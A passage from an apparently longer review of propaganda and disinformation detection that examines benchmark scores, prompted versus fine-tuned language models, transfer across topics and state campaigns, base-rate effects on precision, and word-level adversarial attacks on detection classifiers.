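The organisers of SemEval-2020 later found a bug in the software that scored the passages, but report that correcting it barely changed the ranking. Other competitions added languages and images. SemEval-2023 Task 3 covered 23 techniques in news in nine languages, and SemEval-2024 Task 4 covered 22 techniques in memes in four languages. *BCAmirs at SemEval-2024 Task 4* (2024) uses a model to write a caption for each meme before classifying it. The second ArAIEval competition also included material that combines text and images (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2024).

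The highest score in the table, 0.90, is for detecting disinformation in Arabic tweets, but the organisers used "disinformation" to cover hate speech, offensive language, spam and rumours. Half of the 876 disinformation tweets in the test set were hate speech, and only 33 were rumours. A classifier could miss every rumour and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. A classifier that flagged nothing would still have scored 0.77. The result is therefore good evidence that classifiers can detect abuse and spam but only weak evidence that they can detect false content.

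The competitions also show why test labels need to stay secret. In SemEval-2020, teams could first submit to a development set as often as they liked and see their score each time. The team that ranked first on that set at finding propaganda passages, with an F1 of 0.53, came 25th on the test set with 0.36, probably because it had tuned its system to peculiarities of the development set. Scores that developers report on data they used for tuning may be too high for the same reason.

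### Why techniques are harder than a yes or no

Classifiers usually score higher when they only have to decide whether a text is propaganda than when they have to name the technique or find the passage. On the same English news sentences, the best scores in *ProBel*, published in August 2026, were 0.74 for the yes-or-no decision, 0.39 for naming techniques and 0.26 for finding and naming passages. These scores use different measures, but the gap also has other causes.

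A classifier can correctly label a text as propaganda without identifying the techniques in it. In most of these datasets, a text counts as propaganda if annotators marked at least one technique in it. The invented post about crime in Norland contains flag-waving ("Every true son of Norland") and name calling ("traitors"). A classifier that detected only an appeal to fear would be wrong about every technique but would still correctly label the post as propaganda.

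Many techniques are also too rare for models to learn. The system that won the SemEval-2020 task of naming techniques had an F1 of 0.77 for loaded language, the most common technique, and 0.08 for the class that merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum. In *ProBel*, 14 of the 23 techniques appear fewer than 20 times in the Arabic test set, and the main fine-tuned model scored zero on 11 of them.

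Passages bring the further problem of boundaries. The usual measure works as follows, with overlap counted in characters and only where the technique is right:

Precision = average over the classifier's passages of (overlap / length of the classifier's passage)

Recall = average over the annotators' passages of (overlap / length of the annotators' passage)

Suppose annotators mark "only traitors want the old days back" (36 characters) as name calling, and the classifier marks only "traitors" (8 characters). Precision is 8/8 = 1, recall is 8/36 = 0.22, and F1 is 0.36, though a moderator would probably be satisfied with either version. If the classifier labels the passage as loaded language instead of name calling, it scores zero.

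Giving the same answer every time earns a higher score on yes-or-no tasks than on identifying techniques. In ArAIEval 2023, always answering "yes" scored 0.66 and the winner scored 0.76, an improvement of 0.10. On the harder task of identifying 23 techniques, always answering "loaded language" scored 0.36 and the winner scored 0.57, an improvement of 0.21.

### Why the scores do not form one ranking

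Ranking the table by score does not show whether detection has improved since 2019, because the scores can come from different tasks. In the 2019 competition on English news, the best score for finding passages and naming their techniques was 0.25. The 2020 competition used largely the same kind of articles but split the task in two. The best score was 0.52 for finding passages, where teams no longer had to name a technique, and 0.62 for naming techniques, where teams received the correct passages. Neither score can be compared with the 0.25 from 2019.

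The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking within one competition. On complete memes in 2021, the team LT3-UGent ranked 14th by micro-F1, scoring 0.33, below the 0.35 obtained by answering "smears" every time. The same answers ranked second by macro-F1, which gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones. A researcher looking for rare techniques might choose this system, though someone who wants to know how often a typical label is right would reject it.

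Even two scores on the same measure may not be comparable if the share of propaganda in the data differs. That share was 66 per cent in the ArAIEval test set, 28 per cent in the English part of *ProBel* and 15 per cent in HQP. F1 for the propaganda class generally falls as propaganda becomes rarer, because the same rate of false alarms then produces more wrong flags for every correct one. A fair comparison needs the same test texts, labels and measure, which in practice means comparing systems within one study.

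### Prompted and fine-tuned language models

The winners of these competitions mostly fine-tuned BERT-type models, often several at once. Researchers later tested whether larger language models can do the same tasks from instructions alone. *ProBel* includes two of the most capable models in this literature, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both companies have since released stronger ones.

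The English part of the dataset consists of news, and the Arabic part combines news with about 5,700 posts from November 2023 on the Israeli–Palestinian war. The table shows macro-F1 for the yes-or-no decision, micro-F1 for techniques and overlap F1 for passages. GPT-5 and Gemini received definitions of the labels but no labelled examples.

| Model | Arabic: yes or no | Arabic: techniques | Arabic: passages | English: yes or no | English: techniques | English: passages |
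|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 0.380 | 0.466 | 0.000 | 0.419 | 0.162 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.595 | 0.309 | 0.184 | 0.663 | 0.276 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.553 | 0.297 | 0.200 | 0.661 | 0.284 | 0.218 |
| BERT (AraBERT for Arabic), fine-tuned | 0.746 | 0.529 | 0.249 | 0.719 | 0.293 | 0.227 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for each task | 0.778 | 0.582 | – | 0.732 | 0.392 | – |
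| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned for all tasks at once | 0.763 | 0.575 | 0.362 | 0.735 | 0.272 | 0.241 |

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting for the yes-or-no decision in both languages. Even BERT, a small model from 2018, beat GPT-5 and Gemini after fine-tuning. In identifying propaganda techniques in Arabic, both prompted models did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. The advantage of fine-tuning was less clear for techniques in English, where GPT-5 and Gemini were level with the fine-tuned Qwen model and only the fine-tuned Llama was far ahead.

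These numbers depend heavily on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5's Arabic yes-or-no score from 0.595 to 0.646 and lowered Gemini's from 0.553 to 0.505. GPT-5 and Gemini also answered all the tasks in a single prompt, while the smaller open models got a separate prompt for each task. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5 the combined prompt with reasoning, its Arabic score rose from 0.439 to 0.642 without any training, but its English score fell from 0.683 to 0.598. A better prompt might close part of the gap for GPT-5 and Gemini too.

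Fine-tuned models probably outperform prompted ones partly because they learn the habits of a particular group of annotators, such as how strong a word must be before they call it loaded. Definitions rarely specify that threshold, and a prompted model that deviates from the annotators' habits scores lower even where its labels are defensible. Labelled examples in the prompt can help, but not reliably. Adding three similar examples to Qwen2.5's prompt raised its Arabic yes-or-no score to 0.688 but slightly lowered its English score.

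The study by Creanga and colleagues seems to contradict this pattern, because a prompted Gemini Flash 2.5 outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 is years older, so the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with progress between model generations. The models also only had to list the techniques in a whole article, without finding the passages that used them.

A cleaner comparison uses the same model both ways. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, October 2026) tested Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, on 1,266 Indian news articles in which annotators had marked 3,922 passages with 20 techniques. In its method, ReCoT, the model writes out its reasoning before it marks passages. A program keeps a new version of the reasoning only if it makes the model's marked passages match the annotators' more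 closely, and reuses good versions as examples for other articles. After 25 rounds, a few of these examples go into the final prompt.

With plain instructions, Mistral scored 0.263 on a measure of overlap averaged over techniques. ReCoT raised this to 0.364, and fine-tuning to 0.412. Afroz and colleagues emphasise that ReCoT reaches 88 per cent of the fine-tuned score while also giving reasons. But when common techniques count for more, ReCoT scores 0.347 and fine-tuning 0.538, so ReCoT reaches only 64 per cent. ReCoT also needs labelled articles to select the reasoning, so it does not save developers the cost of annotation.

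The same study illustrates that a score means little outside its own test. It includes a system based on the design that won the passage task of SemEval-2020 with a score of 0.52. On that competition's dataset, the system scored 0.093 under the new measure with the techniques included.

Few newer competition results cover propaganda in posts. CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking competition, has no propaganda task in 2026. According to *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), teams link posts about science to the studies they refer to, check claims that contain numbers or dates, and generate full fact-checking articles.

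### Techniques and intentions in tweets about Ukraine

The most detailed recent test on posts alone uses tweets from HQP, the dataset on which a fine-tuned BERTweet had reached an AUC of 0.92 in deciding whether a tweet was propaganda. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, May 2026) tests how well language models can also sort such tweets by type, and compares two taxonomies, or systems of labels.

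The existing taxonomy, by Sahitaj and colleagues, describes rhetorical techniques. The new one describes what a post is meant to achieve. To develop it, five annotators wrote down in their own words the intent of each of 300 tweets. GPT-4 grouped these descriptions, and the team revised the groups in discussion. This produced 17 detailed labels in five broad categories:

- **Distort Reality**, for example by reinterpreting history
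- **Shift Blame and Justify Aggression**, such as holding NATO responsible for the war
- **Delegitimise**, which covers attacks on an opponent's moral standing
- **Manufacture Consent and Identity**, which builds loyalty to a group
- **Confuse and Distract**, which creates uncertainty or draws attention elsewhere

The researchers clustered technique labels that tend to occur together into broad categories. Each taxonomy also has a category for no propaganda, so the models assigned one of six categories in both cases.

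Annotators agreed less on the new detailed intent labels (kappa 0.309) than on the detailed technique labels (0.594). Stähelin and colleagues explain that several intentions were often plausible at once. The gap may exaggerate the difference between the taxonomies, though, because 0.594 matches the agreement that Sahitaj and colleagues had obtained with a language model's suggestions, and agreement without those suggestions had been far lower.

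For each taxonomy, the team used 210 tweets for training, 90 for validation and 200 for testing. Half of the tweets in each set were not propaganda. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and three models with 14 billion parameters each, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. All four are small compared with the leading models. In the direct version, the model chose a broad category directly. In the hierarchical version, it first named a detailed label and then the category. The table shows weighted F1 scores.

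| Labels | Training | Prompt | GPT-4.1-nano | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | Direct | 0.379 | 0.554 | 0.536 | 0.483 |
| Intent | None | Hierarchical | 0.225 | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.333 |
| Intent | Fine-tuned | Direct | 0.477 | 0.562 | 0.630 | **0.685** |
| Intent | Fine-tuned | Hierarchical | 0.571 | 0.554 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Technique | None | Direct | 0.405 | 0.439 | 0.554 | 0.519 |
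| Technique | None | Hierarchical | 0.429 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.373 |
| Technique | Fine-tuned | Direct | 0.574 | 0.511 | 0.612 | 0.597 |
| Technique | Fine-tuned | Hierarchical | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.657 | **0.661** |

A classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.33 on this test, and one that recognised all the tweets without propaganda but put every propaganda tweet in the wrong category would score 0.50. The best result, 0.685, is well above both of these scores but still includes many wrong categories. With only 200 tweets, a score near 0.67 can be off by 0.06 or 0.07 in either direction by chance, so the difference between 0.685 and 0.661 is not meaningful. The order of these two results is reversed under macro-F1, which is 0.539 for intent and 0.560 for technique.

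Fine-tuning on only 210 tweets raised scores in all 16 comparisons. The gain ranged from 0.01 for Phi-4 with the direct prompt and intent labels to 0.47 for Qwen2.5 with the hierarchical prompt and technique labels. This agrees with the yes-or-no results from *ProBel*.

In the paper's table, hierarchical prompting raised the technique-label scores of all four fine-tuned models by 0.05 to 0.09, but on the intent labels it helped only GPT-4.1-nano and made the other three worse. The abstract, however, describes the method as especially useful for the more ambiguous intent labels after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, hierarchical prompting usually lowered the score, probably because a wrong first answer led the model to a wrong second one.

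#### False alarms on heated tweets

Stähelin and colleagues then counted the most frequent words in the correctly and incorrectly classified tweets. Almost all the tweets contained words such as "Ukraine", "Russia" and "war". Non-propaganda tweets that the models had flagged tended to contain stronger words as well, including "Nazi", "genocide", "terrorist" and insults. Before fine-tuning, the models often flagged tweets that mentioned the war alongside Nazi comparisons, even when the author was reporting or criticising such language. A journalist quoting propaganda to refute it could easily trigger such a false alarm.

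Hierarchical prompting increased false alarms in the models without fine-tuning. Once a model had named a technique, it tended to choose a propaganda category. After fine-tuning, the models mostly did not flag neutral war reports, especially those with links and descriptions of events. The remaining false alarms were mainly on polarised tweets, such as explicit accusations of genocide.

Word counts show which words accompany the errors, but not whether those words cause them. To test this, the researchers would have to replace "Nazi" with a milder word in the same tweets and see whether the decision changed. Some of the errors may also come from HQP's labelling rule, which counts only pro-Russian propaganda. The words in the false alarms include the pro-Ukrainian hashtags "closethesky" and "sendnatotoukraine", and a model that flagged these slogans was wrong under that rule.

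The fine-tuned models mostly confused related propaganda categories, such as shifting blame and delegitimising an opponent. They did best on the category for patriotic and catchy appeals. These appeals often contain hashtags such as "istandwithrussia", so a few fixed strings are nearly enough to identify them.

### Does disagreement between annotators limit accuracy?

Researchers often attribute low scores to low agreement among the people labeling the posts. They argue that no program can reliably predict a label people cannot agree on. Some of the test labels will be arbitrary, and even an ideal classifier will get those wrong about as often as another person would. Similar posts with different labels also give the model contradictory examples during training. Stähelin and colleagues explain their own results this way. With fine-tuning and hierarchical prompts, each of the four models scored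 about 0.05 higher on the technique labels, which had the higher agreement.

Agreement between two people is not a ceiling, however, because test labels usually combine several judgements. Suppose that three annotators label each post independently, that each is right 80 per cent of the time and that half of the posts are propaganda. Then:

Two annotators agree: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Kappa: (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36

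The majority is right: 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

A classifier that was always right would match 90 per cent of these majority labels, although two annotators would agree on only 68 per cent of posts. A trained classifier can come close to 90 per cent even if its training labels contain errors, as long as the errors are random and there are enough examples for them to cancel out. Stähelin and colleagues describe a tweet whose seven votes were split three, two and two between categories. One of their fine-tuned models still chose the category with three votes, though a single case could be luck.

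The models' scores also do not consistently follow agreement between annotators. With fine-tuning and direct prompts, three of the four models did better on the intent labels, where agreement was lower, and one of these scores was the best in the study. The comparison is loose because the two taxonomies used different propaganda tweets, and the kappa values measure agreement on the detailed labels, whereas the models' scores are for the broad categories. Half of each test set was also made up of non-propaganda tweets, which the kappa values do not cover.

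The Indian news study offers a more direct comparison because its researchers measured people and models in nearly the same way. The average overlap F1 between the passages marked by pairs of annotators was 0.63, while the fine-tuned Mistral model scored 0.412 against the final labels. The annotators' figure comes from only 20 articles, which the researchers chose partly because they were difficult, so people might agree even more on ordinary articles. Disagreement between annotators can therefore explain only part of the model's errors, and better models or more training data could still raise the score.

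The calculation with three annotators assumes that their errors are independent and that every post has a right answer. Neither assumption is certain to hold for political texts. If annotators share a political bias, a classifier that learns it could score higher than one that judges every post correctly.

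## Tests on new topics, sources and periods, and at realistic rates of propaganda

A platform's filter has to classify posts written after it was trained. Researchers simulate this with transfer tests, in which the training and test texts differ in topic, source or period. Nobody edits the test texts to fool the classifier, so any drop in its score comes from ordinary differences between the two sets.

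### How a classifier learns the source instead of the propaganda

Source leakage is a common reason for such drops. It occurs when a classifier can tell the classes apart by who wrote the texts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 propaganda posts from five accounts and 1,000 ordinary posts from 1,000 other users:

1. The five accounts have habits that have nothing to do with propaganda. One ends every post with the same hashtag, and another always links to the same website.
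2. The developer splits the posts at random, so all five accounts appear in both the training data and the test data.
3. Training gives most weight to whatever separates the classes most easily. The hashtag and the link do this almost perfectly, so the classifier has little need for subtler signs of manipulation.
4. The same hashtag and link appear in the test posts, and the classifier gets a high score.
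5. A sixth account then posts similar propaganda without them, and the classifier misses it. It may also flag an ordinary user who happens to use the hashtag.

A random split cannot expose this problem because the shortcut works equally well in both parts. Researchers have to keep a whole group of posts out of the training data:

| Kept out of training | Shortcuts that stop working |
|---|---|
| Whole outlets or accounts | The source's slogans, links and writing habits |
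| A whole news event | Names, places and claims specific to that event |
| Everything after a certain date | Hashtags and topics of the training period |
| A whole dataset | All of these, plus the way its creators chose and labelled posts |

Rashkin and colleagues held out whole outlets, and their classifier's F1 fell sharply. Holding out an event matters most for rumours, since one rumour can start dozens of nearly identical threads and a random split puts some of them in training and some in testing. With the five events in PHEME, a researcher can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each event has served as the test. The ordinary posts also need to come from different users in training and testing, because otherwise a classifier can succeed by recognising the users.

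Researchers can also expose shortcuts by writing test sentences without them. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) turned question-and-answer pairs into short true and false statements, such as "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." Existing misinformation detectors did well on AntiVax, a standard dataset, but their performance was up to 39.8 per cent lower on the new statements, only slightly better than guessing. Because the statements contain no cues except the facts, the drop suggests that the detectors had relied on topic and style. The result is less relevant to propaganda detection, where style can be legitimate evidence.

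### From news and speeches to tweets

Wang and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on one type of text worked on another, using tweets, news articles, single sentences from other news articles, and political speeches. For the speeches, they treated Joseph Goebbels as more propagandistic than Winston Churchill, and Donald Trump as more propagandistic than Barack Obama, but acknowledged that all four had given some propagandistic speeches. Half of the texts in each dataset counted as propaganda.

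The table shows the results of their own model, a BiLSTM trained on pairs of texts to give the more propagandistic text in each pair a higher score. They designed it to transfer well, even if it then did somewhat worse on familiar data. The accuracy figures follow from the precision and recall.

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Tweets | – | – | 0.79 | – |
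| News articles | News articles | – | – | 0.86 | – |
| News articles | Tweets | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| News sentences | Tweets | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Speech sentences | Tweets | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Tweets | News articles | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Tweets | News sentences | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| (Flag every text) | Any of these | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

F1 scores make the transfer results of Wang and colleagues, many of which they describe as reasonably good, look better than they are. A drop from 0.79 to 0.65 seems modest, but a program that flags everything scores 0.67 on a balanced test. The model reached similar scores mainly by flagging most texts, and its accuracy on tweets was at best nine percentage points above guessing. Logistic regression flagged too few texts instead. After training on tweets, it had an F1 of 0.82 on other tweets but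 only 0.30 on news articles, because it missed four fifths of the propaganda.

Two obvious remedies, training on more kinds of text and removing proper nouns, did not help. Logistic regression trained on news articles scored 0.62 on news sentences, but only 0.54 when the training data also included speeches and tweets. Removing proper nouns should make a model rely less on topics, but it lowered the score of a model trained on news articles and tested on tweets from 0.51 to 0.43.

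These tests cannot isolate the cause of the failure because the length, style, topic and period of the texts all change at once. The meaning of the label also changes, since annotators judged the news sentences, while the tweets and news articles were labelled according to their source.

### New topics in HQP+

Maarouf and colleagues kept the platform and the labelling procedure the same and changed the topic. To HQP's posts about the war in Ukraine, they added 1,000 posts related to Muslims in India and 1,000 related to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The annotators judged 337 and 256 of these to be propaganda. The larger dataset is called HQP+, and BERTweet had these average scores on it:

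| Topic | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Anti-Muslim propaganda | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Anti-Uyghur propaganda | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Maarouf and colleagues call the performance "largely robust across contexts", but they trained the model on all three topics together and split the posts at random. The training data therefore included about 700 posts on each of the smaller topics. The experiment shows that one model can learn several topics, with few examples of some of them. To test how a model trained only on the war would handle India or Xinjiang, they would have had to keep posts on those topics out of training.

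Even with those examples, the model missed about half of the anti-Muslim propaganda. The estimate is rough because each test included only about 200 posts on that topic, and recall varied considerably between runs.

The researchers' word counts suggest one reason why a model trained on one topic might fail on another. Propaganda contained more words for negative emotions than other posts did when the topic was Ukraine or the Uyghurs, but fewer when it was India (2.9 per cent of words, against 3.4 per cent). If a classifier had learned to treat negative language as a sign of propaganda, that language would therefore mislead it on posts about India.

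### From one month to the next

Propaganda also changes within a single campaign. In *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations*, published in July 2020, Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues tested whether a campaign's posts in one month help to find its posts in the next. They compared millions of posts from 2015 to 2018 that Twitter and Reddit had attributed to Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns with posts by ordinary and politically engaged Americans. Their classifier used features such as a post's timing, word count, emotional tone and links, and how it related to what everyone else was posting.

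Across 463 experiments, the classifier consistently distinguished the campaigns' posts from those of normal users. It found posts from the following month relatively easily, but performed worse the further ahead the researchers tested. Venezuelan activity was the easiest to track and Russian activity the hardest.

*Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?* explains that the features that gave campaigns away differed between campaigns and changed over time. Russian accounts, for example, combined links to local news with mentions of national politicians, whereas normal users would be more likely to mention the local mayor. Venezuelan accounts only retweeted certain people and topics. The researchers conclude that no single model can find all campaigns. Princeton SPIA (2020) adds their warning that someone must first identify recent activity by a campaign before the method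 can be used, so it can help to follow a known campaign but is a poor way to discover a new one.

### New state actors

The most recent large test separates the effect of time from that of a new actor. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used 20 campaigns that Twitter had disclosed between October 2018 and February 2021, and kept eight of them out of training. They chose ordinary accounts with similar topics and levels of activity for comparison, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising the topic or date alone. Each detector judged a whole account, and half of the test accounts belonged to campaigns. The table gives macro-F1, for which guessing would score about 0.5.

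| Detector | Information used | Familiar campaigns | Known actor, later period | New actor | New actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Statistics on account behaviour | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| BERT | Text of the account's posts | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| MetaTroll | Account data, with adaptation to each campaign | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Fused graph | Similar behaviour across accounts | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
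| IOHunter | Links between accounts, plus text | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

All five detectors did well on familiar campaigns. On a new actor, BERT was no better than guessing, even though it could read all of an account's posts, far more than a filter for single posts receives. IOHunter's performance fell much less, probably because coordinated accounts have to act together whatever they are promoting. A filter that receives one post at a time has no information about that coordination.

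More varied training data also helped. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their detector in the usual way on a single campaign, it scored 0.43 on new actors. With twelve campaigns, it scored 0.62, while its score on familiar campaigns hardly changed (0.91 and 0.90). Recent data improved its scores too. On campaigns from 2021, the detector scored 0.74 with training data up to 2020, but 0.55 without the 2020 data.

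Accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, show how a new operation can differ from those a detector was trained on. They posted 87 per cent of their tweets through Twitter's website or web app instead of a scheduling tool, and only 14 per cent of their tweets were retweets. The detector trained on twelve campaigns found 42 per cent of these GRU-linked accounts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary accounts.

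### Tests in which classifiers transferred well

Some researchers report much better transfer. In *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024), a system trained only on the Russian campaign of October 2018 detected 24,247 of 25,667 accounts in other campaigns, or 94 per cent, with an estimated false-alarm rate of at most 1.75 per cent. In *Inductive detection of Influence Operations via Graph Learning* (2023), Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson trained and tested across Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations and also found that detection generalised well. They had deliberately chosen content and network features that were not specific to any operation.

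These results fit the pattern in IOHunter's scores, since both systems used more than the wording of posts. The choice of ordinary accounts may explain part of the remaining difference. The 2024 system was tested on new campaigns but the same collection of ordinary accounts, so only one of the two classes changed. Tian and Rizoiu matched ordinary accounts to each held-out campaign, which makes the test harder and closer to what a platform would face.

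Tests on misinformation also give mixed results. *E-CaTCH* (2025) describes a model that combines text, images and the development of an event over time. The model was 88 to 90 per cent accurate when its developers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, with no further training. However, accuracy can hide poor results on the rarer class, and the model had much more information than a single post provides. In *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026), researchers trained models on false claims by the former Brazilian president Jair Bolsonaro and tested them on a second dataset. The best macro-F1 was 0.72. They also tested two models month by month, always on a month after the training and validation data, so that the models could not learn about future events. One of the two gave less consistent results than the other.

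### What can go wrong without a check

Researchers sometimes apply a classifier to new data without testing its accuracy on that data. Chang and Lin (2021), in *Detecting Propaganda on the Sentence Level during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, trained RoBERTa on 15,371 titles from Reddit. They labelled each title "pro-China" or "neutral" according to the forum it came from. The model correctly labelled 89 per cent of other Reddit titles, so they applied it to 7.5 million English tweets about COVID-19 from March 2020. It labelled 62 per cent of them "pro-China".

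That figure is hard to believe. On Reddit, the model had a recall of 86 per cent and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of neutral titles. At those rates on Twitter, about 70 per cent of the tweets would have to be pro-China. The model had probably learned to recognise political forums, and so flagged political tweets. Many of the phrases most typical of the flagged tweets came from an American petition for payments of $2,000 a month and from automated messages about letters to US senators.

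Chang and Lin compared the accounts with scores from a bot detector, but did not have people check a sample of the labels. Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues were more careful in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2022), which applied a news classifier to tweets about the 2019 British election. They joined each user's tweets into texts as long as news articles and inspected some of the results by hand. They found the labels satisfactory but reported no error rate, so the classifier's loss of accuracy on tweets is unknown.

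### When propaganda is rare

Even a classifier that transfers perfectly would produce many more false flags on a platform than in a test. Maarouf and colleagues put propaganda well below 0.1 per cent of social-media content, against 15 per cent in HQP. The formula for precision shows the effect of such a low base rate:

Precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

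The false-alarm rate is the share of non-propaganda posts that the classifier flags. Take 100,000 posts, of which 100 are propaganda, and a classifier with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

- Correct flags: 90% of 100 = 90
- False flags: 5% of 99,900 = 4,995
- Precision: 90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

On a balanced test with 50,000 posts of each kind, the same classifier would correctly flag 45,000 propaganda posts and wrongly flag 2,500 ordinary ones, a precision of 95 per cent. Its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases. Precision differs only because ordinary posts vastly outnumber propaganda at realistic rates.

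If one post in 1,000 were propaganda, the precision of HQP's BERTweet classifier would fall from 69 to about 1.2 per cent, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the original test. This may be too pessimistic for an ordinary stream, because the other posts in HQP are also about the war, and holiday photos or football results should be easier to tell from Russian propaganda. A platform could also raise the base rate by running the classifier only on posts about the war. However, one in 1,000 is an upper limit for an unfiltered stream. At one in 10,000, the classifier in the worked example would have a precision of about 0.2 per cent.

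### Ranking posts for human review

A common reply is that a flag need not lead to removal. The platform can use the scores to rank posts and have moderators read those at the top. Even a precision of 1.8 per cent is useful, because moderators would find propaganda in about one of every 57 posts they read, compared with one in 1,000 if they picked posts at random. But they would still have to read more than 5,000 posts to find 90 that contain propaganda.

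The usual threshold of 0.5 is therefore a poor choice for review. A better method is to sort the posts by score and set the threshold according to how many the moderators can read. The table compares the classifier above with two invented stricter settings, again for 100,000 posts with 100 propaganda posts among them:

| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
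|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Review of 460 posts | 60% | 0.4% | 60 | 400 | 13% |
| Automatic removal | 40% | 0.002% | 40 | 2 | 95% |

A precision of 13 per cent may be enough when moderators review each flagged post, since they can dismiss the false flags. Automatic removal needs far higher precision because every false flag removes a post that isn't propaganda. Maarouf and colleagues warn that false positives are costly to fact-check and may infringe free speech.

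Most benchmarks are too small to show whether a classifier meets such a standard. HQP's test set has about 5,000 posts without propaganda. Even if a classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.06 per cent, 30 times the rate in the last row. AUC does not show whether a classifier meets the standard either, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no platform would use.

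A platform also has to keep checking its threshold as topics and campaigns change. Moderators' decisions on flagged posts show the precision directly. To estimate recall, moderators have to read a random sample of the posts below the threshold. With the review setting in the table, a sample of 5,000 of those posts would contain about two that the classifier missed.

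## Attacks that change a few characters or words

A robustness test uses a program that changes a few words or characters in each text to try to find an adversarial example, a version that misleads the classifier. The transfer tests used posts that nobody had edited for this purpose.

Przybyła and colleagues trace the earliest robustness tests of misinformation detectors to *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2019 paper in which Zhou, Guan and colleagues made simple edits by hand. Manual tests can prove that a weakness exists, but they only cover weaknesses the researcher has thought of. Later studies automated the search, but nearly every one used its own dataset, classifier and attack, so their results were hard to compare. BODEGA was a response to this problem.

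### How a program finds a change that works

Most attack programs follow the same general procedure:

1. **Find the words the decision leans on.** The program hides one word at a time, submits the text, and records how far the classifier's score moves.
2. **Try near-equivalents.** Starting with the most influential word, it tries synonyms, other words that fit the sentence, or misspellings.
3. **Keep what helps and stop at a flip.** If no single change is enough, the program keeps the one that moved the score furthest and goes on to the next word.

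The first step alone takes about one query per word, so long texts are expensive to attack.

In the BODEGA example with "the hysteria of the left", the 26th attempt replaced "Despite" with "Given" and lowered the BiLSTM's propaganda score from 94.76 to 45.35 per cent, just below the threshold. This one-word change cut the implied odds of propaganda by a factor of about 22, from 18 to 1 in favour to 1.2 to 1 against.

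BODEGA rates each altered text with a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = decision changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Similarity of characters = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

An edit is the insertion, removal or replacement of one character. Turning "Despite" into "Given" takes six edits, and the original sentence has 131 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. A separate language model, BLEURT, rates the similarity of meaning. Suppose it gives this pair 0.8 (an assumed value). The score is then:

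1 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.76

A failed attack scores 0, and an attack method's score is the average over all texts. A method that flipped half of the texts with changes of this quality would score 0.38. Another method could also score 0.38 by flipping nearly every text with much cruder changes, so the flip rate and the two similarities need to be read separately.

### Why one word can decide

A single sentence gives a classifier little evidence. Sentences in BODEGA's propaganda task average about 22 words, and the classifiers were trained on fewer than 13,000 sentences. Some ordinary words will occur more often in the propaganda examples, either by chance in such a small sample or because they are common in argumentative writing. "Despite" may well be one of them. A classifier that has learned these associations counts such words as evidence of propaganda, along with the loaded words. If the total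 is close to the threshold, removing one such word is enough to change the classification.

One example in the propaganda task is a sentence about a hurricane that destroyed about 70,000 homes in Puerto Rico. When the attack program replaced the first "homes" with "houses", the BiLSTM's classification changed. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that the propaganda classifier seems to rely on features of style, which an attacker can alter without changing the message.

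Changing a character can have a similar effect. The misspelling breaks the word into unfamiliar tokens, so the classifier loses most of the evidence the word provided.

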